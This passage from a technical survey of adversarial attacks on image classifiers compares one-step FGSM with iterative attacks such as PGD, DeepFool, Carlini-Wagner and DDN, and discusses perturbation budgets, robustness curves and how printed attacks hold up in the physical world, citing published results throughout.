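However, small differences in loss can change the predicted label. On the hardened MNIST network, 40 steps from one random start left 93.2% of the digits correctly classified. Increasing the steps to 100 reduced this to 91.8%, while using 20 starts of 40 steps each reduced it to 90.4%. With 20 starts of 100 steps each, it fell to 89.3%. The restarts took far more computation than the extra steps, but without them, nearly 3% of the digits would have been wrongly counted as robust after a single 40-step run.

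### When one step is nearly as good

Carlini and Wagner compared one-step and iterative attacks by searching over ε separately for each image and recording the smallest value that worked. This removes one of the disadvantages FGSM has when every image gets the same budget. The iterative attack used steps of 1/256, or about one level. The sizes below are averages over successful attacks only, converted to levels from their 0-to-1 scale.

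| Images | Wrong label | One-step: success | One-step: size | Iterative: success | Iterative: size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | any | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | random target | 2% | 16 | 99% | 2.6 |
| ImageNet | least likely | 0% | – | 98% | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest target | 99% | 3.8 | 100% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | random target | 51% | 7.4 | 100% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | hardest target | 1% | 87 | 100% | 5.9 |
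| MNIST | easiest target | 100% | 56 | 100% | 36 |
| MNIST | random target | 42% | 66 | 100% | 48 |
| MNIST | hardest target | 0% | – | 100% | 66 |

On ImageNet, when any wrong label counted as success, both attacks needed a perturbation of about 0.004, or one level. One level is the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store, and the first step of this iterative attack is itself a one-level FGSM step, so the two attacks can't differ when that step already changes the label. The ImageNet result therefore doesn't show that iteration is unnecessary for untargeted attacks in general. On CIFAR-10, where the easiest target took more than one level, the one-step perturbation was nearly twice as large as the iterative one.

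The contrast is much greater when the attacker chooses the label. For a random target label on ImageNet, one step succeeded on 2% of the images and iteration on 99%. The likely reason is that with 1,000 categories, a photograph has many boundaries close by, and a rough direction will cross one of them. But the region of one particular label may be small and lie behind several others, so the attack probably has to adjust its direction as it goes. With only ten labels, one step in a fixed direction still reached a random target about half the time.

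The attacker's ability to choose the label matters when the reviewer sees only that label, because it then has to be plausible. A tester who tried only FGSM would wrongly conclude that attackers can almost never choose a plausible label.

The search over ε also matters. In the ImageNet tests with fixed budgets described earlier, FGSM never caused errors on more than about 69% of the images, even with 32 levels. Carlini and Wagner's one-step attack, which searched over ε, found a wrong label for every image. The two studies also differ in other ways, but part of the gap is probably due to overshoot, where a step passes through a region with a wrong label and ends where the label is correct again. An attack that tries several step sizes for each image avoids this.

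### Comparisons on recent models

Carlini and Wagner's networks are about ten years old, but newer tests also show that the benefit of iteration varies widely. The gap between one-step and iterative attacks can be wide on undefended models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, attacked a convolutional version of CLIP on six collections of images, for which the paper's standard budget is one level. The model classified 61.3% of the unaltered images correctly on average. FGSM reduced this to 16.3%, and the iterative attack APGD reduced it to 0.6%.

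The average combines very different results from the individual collections. On pictures of aircraft models, FGSM alone cut CLIP's accuracy from an already low 19.6% to 0.3%. The aircraft categories are hard to tell apart, so presumably a small change in roughly the right direction was enough to produce a wrong label. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, FGSM cut accuracy from 89.1% to 49.6%, while APGD cut it to 2.7%. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have believed that about half of those pictures were safe.

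The gap between one-step and iterative attacks is smaller on networks trained to resist attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports that, on one such network, FGSM succeeded against 13% of CIFAR-10 images and PGD against 18%, both with a budget of 8 levels. On the network trained by Mądry and colleagues, FGSM lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 56.1%, and 20 steps of PGD lowered it to 45.8%. In both cases the one-step attack caused roughly a quarter fewer errors than the iterative one.

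One explanation is that such training makes the network closer to linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same distance in networks trained this way than in ordinary ones, so the first gradient stays accurate over a greater distance. They couldn't say whether being closer to linear makes the networks robust or the other way round.

How much the extra steps matter also depends on the budget. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) compared the perturbations that FGSM and a seven-step PGD attack produced for the same photographs on a Swin transformer, a more recent type of image network. The two perturbations pointed in increasingly different directions as ε grew. When Zhao and Bagchi retrained only the last layer of a hardened network, using FGSM instead of PGD lowered robustness by 0.1 percentage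 points with a budget of 4 levels, 1.1 points with 8 and 5.9 points with 32. They attribute the growing gap to FGSM being the weaker attack. This fits the two-variable example, where the first gradient gives the right direction for both variables until x₁ reaches 0.05.

Many recent tests don't compare one-step and iterative attacks. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used only the iterative attack PGD against LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. That is sensible for finding out how badly a model fails, but it doesn't show how much of the damage one step would have done.

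### Finer perturbations, on screen and on paper

One-step and iterative attacks also produce pictures that look different. Kurakin and colleagues described the difference in 2016, after attacking Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with budgets from 2 to 128 levels.

With one step, even the smallest budget halved the network's accuracy. Raising the budget to 32 levels made little further difference, but beyond that accuracy slowly fell, to almost zero at 128. By then the perturbation had destroyed the picture, and people couldn't recognise it either. Such an image is no longer an adversarial example, so we can learn very little about the classifier from its error rate at that budget.

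The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM with budgets below 48 levels, but it didn't improve with larger budgets. The least-likely class method made the network misclassify most images even with fairly small budgets. Both methods left finer patterns that didn't ruin the picture, and they didn't always use the whole budget.

An iterative attack can produce a smaller perturbation than FGSM with the same budget because a pixel value whose gradient keeps changing sign steps up and down and may end close to where it started. If the final changes were spread evenly between −ε and ε, the L2 size of the perturbation would be only 58% of FGSM's. Kurakin and colleagues judged by their own impression, without testing viewers, that people would see at most a small amount of noise with a budget of up to 16 levels. They kept to that limit in the rest of their experiments.

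Those experiments tested whether the altered images would still fool the network after a trip through the physical world. The researchers printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to the network again. They did this with two kinds of sample, each of 102 images. One was random. For the other, they preselected images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, with at least 80% confidence. With a budget of 16 levels, the results were:

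| Attack | Accuracy on the files, random images | Accuracy on the photographs, random images | Preselected examples that stopped working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class method | 1.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely class method was by far the strongest on the digital files but the weakest on the photographs, where the network classified 60% of the altered images correctly, compared with 71% to 80% of the unaltered ones. FGSM lost almost none of its strength. Its coarse perturbation survives slight blurring and wrong colours, whereas the iterative perturbations depend on fine patterns that a printer and camera don't reproduce.

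Smaller perturbations were more fragile for every method. With a perturbation of 2 levels, 49.5% of the preselected FGSM examples stopped working, compared with 80.8% and 93.1% for the two iterative methods. An attacker whose images must pass through a camera therefore has a reason to use a larger perturbation than is needed to change the label, and a larger perturbation is easier for a reviewer to notice.

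Preselection made the FGSM examples more durable, as one would expect from choosing the attacks that had worked best, but it unexpectedly made the iterative examples more fragile. Printing and photographing undid 60.0% of the preselected basic iterative examples and 87.5% of the preselected least-likely class examples, compared with 40.4% and 72.2% among random images. An attack that fools the classifier with high confidence on the file may therefore still fail through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes that don't survive printing and photographing.

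Ordinary image processing can also undo an attack, without any printing. In a further test on 1,000 images, changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely class examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative examples. If the deployed system compresses or resizes its inputs, a tester should do the same to the altered images before counting successes.

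This fragility does not protect a classifier, because later attacks account for the printer and camera when calculating the perturbation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) does this with a budget of only 4 levels.

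## Why one budget does not fit every input

The size of the perturbation needed to change an input's label depends on how far the input is from the decision boundary, and some inputs are many times further away than others. A single budget is therefore far larger than necessary for some inputs and too small for others. For a linear classifier, we can calculate the required size exactly for each input.

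### Five images, five distances

The most that a budget of ε can shift a linear classifier's score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the label changes when that shift uses up the whole score. The distance to the boundary is therefore

L∞ distance = |f(x)| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives this formula and its L2 counterpart, which divides by the Euclidean length of the weights instead. The two formulas produce the 3.6 and 5 levels found earlier for the two-pixel image.

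Now take the linear classifier with 150,528 pixel values and weights of +0.001 or −0.001. Each level of budget shifts its score by 0.59. Here are five images that it labels correctly, with confidences calculated as in logistic regression:

| Score | Confidence | Distance in levels | Whole levels needed | Score after 8 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.85 | 1 | −4.2 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 1.69 | 2 | −3.7 |
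| 1.7 | 85% | 2.88 | 3 | −3.0 |
| 2.9 | 95% | 4.91 | 5 | −1.8 |
| 4.7 | 99% | 7.96 | 8 | −0.02 |

A budget of 3 levels changes the labels of the first three images but not the other two. A budget of 8 levels changes all five, but the first image needs only 1. At 8 levels, the classifier goes from 62% confidence in that image's correct label to 99% confidence in the wrong one, but the image also has more speckle that a reviewer could notice.

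(Not every pixel value has to move by the rounded-up amount. In the second image, it is enough to move 70% of the values by two levels and the rest by one.)

Within this classifier, a higher confidence means a greater distance from the boundary, but this is not necessarily true when we compare different classifiers. If we double every weight and the constant term, all the scores double and the confidences rise, but the boundary does not move. In a neural network, even two images with the same score can lie at different distances from the boundary, because the gradient differs from image to image.

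A tester could replace the weights in the formula with the gradient at the original image, but the result is only as accurate as the straight-line approximation. For the curved two-variable classifier in the previous section, f starts at 1 and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 1.2, so the formula gives a distance of 0.83, while the true distance is about 0.41.

With more than two labels, an input has a separate distance to each wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, this distance is the gap between the two labels' scores divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. The smallest of these distances is the smallest perturbation that can change the label, and it may not lead to the label with the second-highest score. Suppose "husky" leads "wolf" by 2 points and "sled" by 3, and each level of perturbation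 can close the first gap by 0.5 points and the second by 1. Then "wolf" is 4 levels away and "sled" is only 3. The easiest wrong label to reach may therefore be one that a reviewer would question.

### How far the distances spread in real networks

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the smallest L2 perturbations of 100 CIFAR-10 images. They used two networks of the same design, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on altered images. Both classified all 100 unaltered images correctly. The number of images whose label changed within each size follows from the accuracies they report:

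| L2 size, 0-to-1 scale | Root-mean-square change per value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 levels | 46 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 levels | 98 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 100 | 28 |
| 1 | 4.6 levels | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 9.2 levels | 100 | 97 |

On the adversarially trained network, five images needed a perturbation of at most 0.1, while three needed more than 2, which is more than twenty times as much. The search gives only upper bounds, so the true distances may be somewhat smaller, but one budget would suit all the images only if the search had greatly overestimated the distances for those three. The ordinary network's distances are closer together, and a budget of 0.5 covers every image, though nearly half needed at most 0.1.

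Paiton and colleagues found no consistent L2 size at which a perturbation made an image ambiguous to a person. One ship with a perturbation of 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a larger perturbation, 1.2, was still clearly a horse. These are the researchers' own impressions of a few pictures, but they show how a shared budget could produce a proper adversarial example from one image and alter another so much that a person would no longer give it its original label. Göpfert and colleagues make the general point that how easily people detect a perturbation depends on the image it is added to.

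### What the shared budget cost FGSM

DeepFool is an iterative attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary separately for each image. To compare it with FGSM, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had to choose a single ε for FGSM, and they knew of no general rule for choosing it. They took the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. They couldn't require 100% because, on some datasets, a few images kept their correct labels however large ε became.

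The L2 sizes below are averages, given as a percentage of each image's L2 length. The last two columns show how many times larger FGSM's perturbations were than DeepFool's. The L∞ comparison uses a version of DeepFool that minimises the L∞ size.

| Network | Images | DeepFool, L2 | FGSM, L2 | Ratio, L2 | Ratio, L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 100% | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 39% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
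| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | 13 | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | 25 | – |

On the first network, FGSM's perturbation was as large as the image in L2 norm. On GoogLeNet, it was 25 times as large as DeepFool's. The shared budget accounts for only part of this, because FGSM also uses a poorer direction and wasn't designed to keep the L2 norm small.

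The effect of the measure is the easiest to separate, because FGSM's perturbations are the same in both ratio columns, while DeepFool minimised whichever size was being compared. Dividing the L2 ratio by the L∞ ratio isolates this effect, which is a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 on the four small networks. It arises because FGSM applies the full ε even to pixels that barely affect the score. On a linear classifier with equal weights, the factor would be 1.

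The remaining L∞ ratio of roughly 2 to 3 reflects both the direction of the perturbation and the shared budget. The earlier comparison by Carlini and Wagner did not use a shared budget, yet one-step perturbations for the easiest wrong label were still 1.6 times as large as iterative ones on MNIST and 1.9 times as large on CIFAR-10. If direction mattered equally on the networks in the table, the shared budget enlarged FGSM's perturbations by a factor of at most about 1.8, and made almost no difference on one CIFAR-10 network. This is a rough estimate because the two comparisons used different networks.

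The DeepFool paper gives no L∞ results for the ImageNet networks, so we need another comparison for them. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also compared DeepFool with FGSM, searching for a separate ε for each image instead of using a shared budget. They report median squared L2 distances. Taking square roots gives FGSM perturbations 2.3 times as long as DeepFool's on VGG-19, 3.7 times on ResNet-50 and 4.3 times on Inception v3. Dividing GoogLeNet's ratio of 25 by these numbers leaves a factor of roughly 6 to 11 attributable to the shared budget.

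This estimate is rougher still, since it compares medians with averages and draws on different networks. It may also be too low. FGSM's median change on VGG-19 and ResNet-50 was reported as exactly 0.001 of the pixel range, which was probably the smallest step that the search tried. A finer search might have found smaller FGSM perturbations, in which case the shared budget would explain even more of the gap.

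The plateau that Kurakin and colleagues found between 2 and 32 levels suggests why sharing a budget increases the perturbation so much more on ImageNet. It suggests that most of the images on which FGSM could fool the classifier needed very little perturbation, while the rest were extremely hard to attack. If a tester insists on fooling the classifier on 90% of such images, a few hard ones determine the budget for all the others.

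Part of this gap disappears when someone saves the altered image with every pixel value rounded to the nearest level. A change of 0.001 is a quarter of a level, and DeepFool's median changes on the same networks were about a tenth of a level or less. Rounding would remove a perturbation of a tenth of a level if it were spread evenly. The ImageNet ratios are good evidence about where the boundaries lie, but they don't mean that a reviewer would see a perturbation 25 times fainter.

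Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that further training on unnecessarily large perturbations also harmed networks. Five extra passes through DeepFool images lowered the CIFAR-10 Network in Network's error rate on unaltered test images from 11.5% to 11.2%, while five passes through FGSM images raised it to 21.2%. FGSM training also made some networks easier to attack. To test whether size was the cause, the researchers doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations, and the resulting network became less robust. They suspect that on MNIST such perturbations actually turn one digit into another, such as a 1 into a 7, so the network learns from wrongly labelled images. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported better accuracy after FGSM training, but they used a different training objective.

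### The robustness curve

Instead of choosing one budget, a tester can plot the share of inputs still classified correctly against the perturbation size. This is the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a replacement for accuracy at a single size. (They plot the share of errors, which gives the same curve upside down.)

Each input drops out of the curve when the budget reaches that input's distance from the boundary. For the five images above, the curve starts at 100% and falls to 80% at 1 level, 60% at 2, 40% at 3, 20% at 5 and zero at 8. It stays flat from 3 to 4 levels because no image is 4 levels from the boundary. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) describes the curve as the distribution of the shortest distances to the boundary.

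A real classifier's curve starts at its accuracy on unaltered images, since inputs that are already misclassified need no perturbation. The area under the complete curve equals the average distance to the boundary, counting those inputs as zero. For the five images, it is 3.7 levels. If all five were 3.7 levels from the boundary, the average would be the same, but no attack could change any of their labels with 3 levels, whereas three of our five labels change.

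Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, give enough points to sketch such curves. They attacked each network with AutoAttack at four budgets and averaged the results of five training runs. The percentages are accuracies:

| Network and training | Images | Unaltered | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
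| ResNet-18, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 39.2 | 6.5 | 0.04 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | CIFAR-10 | 74.4 | 68.3 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| WideResNet, PGD | CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| WideResNet, SIP-AT | CIFAR-10 | 86.1 | 81.3 | 75.7 | 63.0 | 36.5 |
| DenseNet-121, ordinary | Birds | 76.9 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet-121, PGD | Birds | 37.4 | 30.8 | 25.0 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
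| DenseNet-121, SIP-AT | Birds | 63.3 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 1.7 |

"PGD" means training on images altered by the PGD attack. SIP-AT, Redgrave and Czajka's method, does the same but leaves the parts of the image that matter most for the label untouched. In the test, the attacks could change any pixel.

The ordinary ResNet-18 loses 52.5 percentage points of accuracy at the first level, so more than half of all test images have a smallest perturbation of one level or less. Another 33% need between one and two levels, and only about four images in 10,000 need more than four. A tester who used only the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels would correctly report an accuracy of zero, but would not find out how small a perturbation the attacker needed.

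Training with PGD changes the shape of the curve. This ResNet-18 loses about 6 points of accuracy at the first level, 6 more at the second, 13 between two and four levels, and 21 between four and eight. At eight levels it still classifies 28% of the images correctly. The distances vary so widely across images that no single budget describes them well. On unaltered images, this network is also 17 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

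The bird photographs are 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10. A budget of one level reduces the ordinary DenseNet's accuracy from 76.9% to almost zero. This fits the earlier argument that tiny changes add up over more pixel values in larger images, although telling 200 species of birds apart is also a harder task. A budget that separates easy images from hard ones on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail to do so on larger photographs.

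Curves also depend on how the size of a perturbation is measured. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, changing from L∞ to L2 only stretches or compresses the curve. For classifiers with curved boundaries, the curve's shape can change too. In one of their examples, every point lies at the same L2 distance from a parabola, so the L2 curve drops all at once while the L∞ curve descends in steps. A tester who cares about both measures needs to compute both curves.

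### Rankings that depend on the budget

If two classifiers' accuracy curves cross, the choice of budget determines which one looks more robust. Of the two hardened bird classifiers in the table, the PGD network is more accurate at 8 levels (5.7% against 1.7%), but the SIP-AT network is more accurate at one level (50.1% against 30.8%). Redgrave and Czajka also surveyed people and found that they nearly always missed the smallest perturbations. A buyer who has human reviewers and chooses the PGD network for its accuracy at 8 levels would therefore get the network that fails more often at one level, where reviewers are least likely to notice the perturbation.

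The ranking of the WideResNets also reverses, somewhere near 2 levels. The PGD network's lead there is only 0.2 points, which is within the variation between training runs, but it grows to a clear 9 points at 8 levels.

Risse and colleagues found a similar reversal among four small networks trained by different methods to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. The network trained with PGD had the lowest error of the four at a budget of one level (38%) and the highest at a budget of 8 levels (92%). A network trained to minimise a provable limit on the loss had errors of 43% and 73% at the same budgets. Both budgets are within the range researchers commonly use.

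Testing at a few more budgets doesn't rule out such reversals. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier makes fewer errors at every budget in the first set and the other makes fewer at every budget in the second. The proof uses specially constructed data, so we can't infer from it how often reversals happen in practice.

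In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ranked 30 published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. In the L2 ranking of 20 defences on CIFAR-10, 17 moved by at least five places as the size changed. In the L∞ ranking of 10 defences on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two places.

Some of these changes in rank mean little. At the standard ImageNet budget of 4 levels, the two leading defences scored 53.9% and 53.8% on a sample of 1,000 images, a difference of one image. At very large budgets, nearly every defence scores close to zero, so small differences can again reorder the list. Scionis and colleagues also saw only one pair of L∞ curves cross beyond the standard budget. The rankings are unstable, but the number of places a defence gains or loses doesn't measure how much robustness a buyer would lose by choosing the wrong one.

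To avoid choosing a budget, the paper ranks defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an ideal defence that combines the best result for every image. On this score, the ImageNet defence that had led at 4 levels came fourth. The area gives every part of the range equal weight, but the paper advises users to consider where on the curve they need robustness. For a system with human reviewers, that is usually where the perturbations are small.

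### The case for a fixed budget

Despite these problems, most researchers have used fixed budgets, and they have had some good reasons to. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. They found that 12 gave results for only one budget, and just 5 examined a range extensively.

One advantage of a fixed budget is that readers can directly compare results from two laboratories that use the same attack with, for example, a budget of 8 levels. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, argue that without standard implementations, high accuracy could mean either a robust network or a weak attack, and they ask researchers to report the attack and all its settings. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, instead treat the smallest perturbation as the most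 comparable measure and built their software around it. Their version of FGSM automatically searches for the smallest successful ε, so users have to agree on a search method rather than on a value of ε. Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each input.

Fixed budgets can also save much computation, because an attack can stop working on an image at its first success. In the L∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used an average of 192 forward and backward passes per image on a defence that failed completely, and 6,691 on one of the strongest. Their own combinations of attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation, were allowed 4,000 to 12,000 passes. At the fixed L∞ budget, AutoAttack found accuracies 0.2 points lower on average than the largest combination did on the 13 defences set aside for testing.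 However, a combination measures accuracy at every budget in one run, whereas AutoAttack has to run again for each additional budget.

A fixed budget also gives a clear pass mark. A buyer can write "at least 60% accuracy at 4 levels" into a contract before the test, and two testers can agree on whether a classifier has met it. But developers may aim only for that mark. Risse and colleagues saw possible signs of this in networks trained to withstand MNIST perturbations of 0.1, whose curves changed slope close to 0.1. Training may have moved the boundaries just beyond the tested distance, which measuring accuracy only at 0.1 would not reveal.

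A pass mark also needs a good reason behind it. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for the budgets that have become standard. If experiments showed that reviewers caught nearly every perturbation above 4 levels and very few below, accuracy at 4 levels would be a sensible requirement for that system. The same requirement might be useless for another set of images or for reviewers with less time.

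Testing at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, as Redgrave and Czajka did, is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the standard budgets and roughly estimates the smallest perturbation for each image. If an attack fails at 2 levels and succeeds at 4, then 4 levels are enough for that image, but a different attack might still succeed at 2.

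## Finding the smallest perturbation for each input

Testing at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels brackets the smallest perturbation for each image only roughly. Some attacks look for it directly. For an original image x, they try to solve this problem:

minimise the size of δ  
so that the classifier gives x + δ a different label,  
and every value of x + δ is a whole number from 0 to 255

A targeted attack replaces "a different label" with one chosen label. The condition on the label is hard to enforce. PGD can enforce a limit on size by clipping, but no comparable operation moves an image to the nearest point with another label. The label also gives an optimiser no useful gradient, because it stays constant until it switches. The methods below handle this in different ways, and they compute anywhere from one gradient per image to tens of thousands.

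### Searching over the budget

The approach that requires the least computation is to search, for each image, for the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget attack works. With FGSM, as in the software of Rauber and colleagues, this takes only one gradient per image, no matter how many values of ε the program tries.

An iterative attack has to start again for each new budget. If a 20-step attack succeeds at 16 levels, a binary search can find a smallest working budget in four more runs. It tries 8 first, then 4 or 12, and keeps halving the interval. The five runs take 100 gradients in total. On the two-variable function from earlier, f = 1 − x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 4x₁x₂, running the iterative attack at budgets 0.01 apart gives a smallest L∞ size of 0.41, which is the true minimum to two decimal places.

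Binary search assumes that an attack which fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one. Attacks that overshoot break this assumption. If FGSM fools the network at 2 levels but not at 8, a search that starts at 8 moves upwards and never tries 2. With FGSM it is safer to try every whole level, since each trial takes little compute. With an iterative attack, the program should also check the label after every step and keep the smallest successful perturbation it finds. *AttackBench* does this for every attack it runs, because many implementations return only the last point, which isn't always the best.

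### DeepFool: treating the classifier as linear

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, takes the exact solution for a linear classifier and applies it repeatedly. With two labels, let f be the score and g its gradient at the current point. Each step adds

r = −f · g / ‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of g. If f were a straight-line function, this would be the shortest move that brings it to zero. For the cat image with f = 25 and g = (3, −4), the formula gives (−3, +4), the perturbation we found earlier. On a curved function the move misses the boundary, so the attack recomputes f and g at the new point and steps again until the label changes. The steps can end exactly on the boundary, so the attack finally multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to push it across.

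With more than two labels, DeepFool uses the difference between each wrong label's score and the original label's score to compute such a move for each wrong label, then takes the shortest one. This requires a gradient for each label at each step.

Here is the two-label version on the two-variable function, starting from (0, 0):

| Steps taken | x₁ | x₂ | f | Gradient of f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
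| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | (−1, 0.2) |
| 1 | 0.962 | −0.192 | 0.74 | (−0.23, −3.65) |
| 2 | 0.974 | 0.010 | −0.01 | none needed, the label has changed |

DeepFool stops after two steps with a perturbation of L2 size 0.97, but the perturbation (0.46, 0.33) also changes the label and has an L2 size of only 0.57.

Like FGSM's step, the first step goes wrong because the term −4x₁x₂ contributes nothing to the gradient at the origin. The second step then takes the shortest route to the boundary from (0.962, −0.192) rather than from (0, 0), and nothing in the formula moves the point back towards where it started. Scaling down the finished perturbation helps little, because the perturbed point reaches the boundary again after a reduction of only 1%.

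The L∞ version does worse on this function. It divides f by the sum of the absolute entries of g and moves every value by the resulting amount. It jumps back and forth for four steps, and the fifth takes it to (1.24, 1.10), three times as far from the origin as necessary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method, DeepFool, is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. They believed its results were good approximations, which seems fair for ordinary networks, but on hardened networks its perturbations can be much larger than necessary. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran three attacks on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD. DeepFool's successful perturbations had an average L2 size of 4.96 on the 0-to-1 scale,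 against 2.08 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.84 for their own. When tested with DeepFool alone, the network kept 93.1% accuracy at an L2 size of 1.5. Using the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks found for each digit reduced this to 67.3%.

DeepFool's published algorithm also has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. A tester who implements it from the paper has to add clipping and then check that the label still changes.

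### Carlini and Wagner: putting a price on failure

Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with a penalty, as Szegedy and colleagues had done in 2013. For L2, they minimise

(L2 size of δ)² + c · max(margin, 0)

In an untargeted attack, the margin is the correct label's pre-softmax score minus the highest one among the other labels. It is positive while the classifier is right. Once the label changes, the penalty is zero and only the perturbation's size is left to reduce, so pushing the input further past the boundary has no benefit.

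The constant c sets how heavily the sum penalizes leaving the label unchanged. On the two-variable function, f itself is the margin. With c = 0.3, the minimum of the sum lies at (0.21, 0.09), where f is still 0.74 and the label is unchanged, because changing it would increase the size term more than it would reduce the penalty term. With c = 0.4, the minimum lies on the boundary at about (0.46, 0.33), which is the smallest perturbation. Unlike DeepFool, this method measures size from the original point throughout, so later steps can undo an early step in a poor direction.

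In this example every larger c has the same minimum in theory. An optimiser may still fail to reach it, because with a large c its first steps go wherever the margin falls fastest and mostly ignore the perturbation's size. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and always succeeded with c above 1 but with larger perturbations. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failed run and lowering it after a successful one. For 70% of images, the perturbation found with the smallest working c was within 5% of the smallest found with any c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

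Each value of c requires a complete optimisation. When Carlini and Wagner tested different versions of the attack, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value. Each image needs its own search because the best c varies too much for all images to share one value. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

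Using the margin instead of the usual training loss also helps keep the perturbation small. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the training loss is nearly flat around the original image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times as steep. A value of c large enough to move the image away from its starting point is therefore far too large near the adversarial example. For random target labels on MNIST, the training loss gave perturbations 25% larger than the margin did.

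The second is how to keep pixel values valid. Clipping after each step can disrupt optimisers whose updates depend on previous steps. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value, on the 0-to-1 scale, as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w, so the pixel value stays in range for any w.

The penalty is also easy to adapt. For example, requiring the wrong label to have the highest score by a minimum margin produces the high-confidence attacks that Biggio and Roli recommend for security tests.

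### Changing the budget while the attack runs

Searching over c is slow because each trial starts again. Rony and colleagues avoid it by dropping the penalty. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), is a PGD attack whose L2 budget moves at every step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and rescale it to a fixed length.
2. Add it to the perturbation. This sets the new direction.
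3. If the current image already had a wrong label, reduce ε by 5%. If not, raise ε by 5%.
4. Stretch or shrink the perturbation so that its L2 size is exactly ε, then clip the pixel values and round them to whole levels.
5. Repeat, and at the end return the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

The attack uses the loss only to choose the perturbation's direction and the label only to choose its size, so it needs no constant to balance the two. Rescaling the gradient solves the flatness problem that led Carlini and Wagner to abandon the usual loss.

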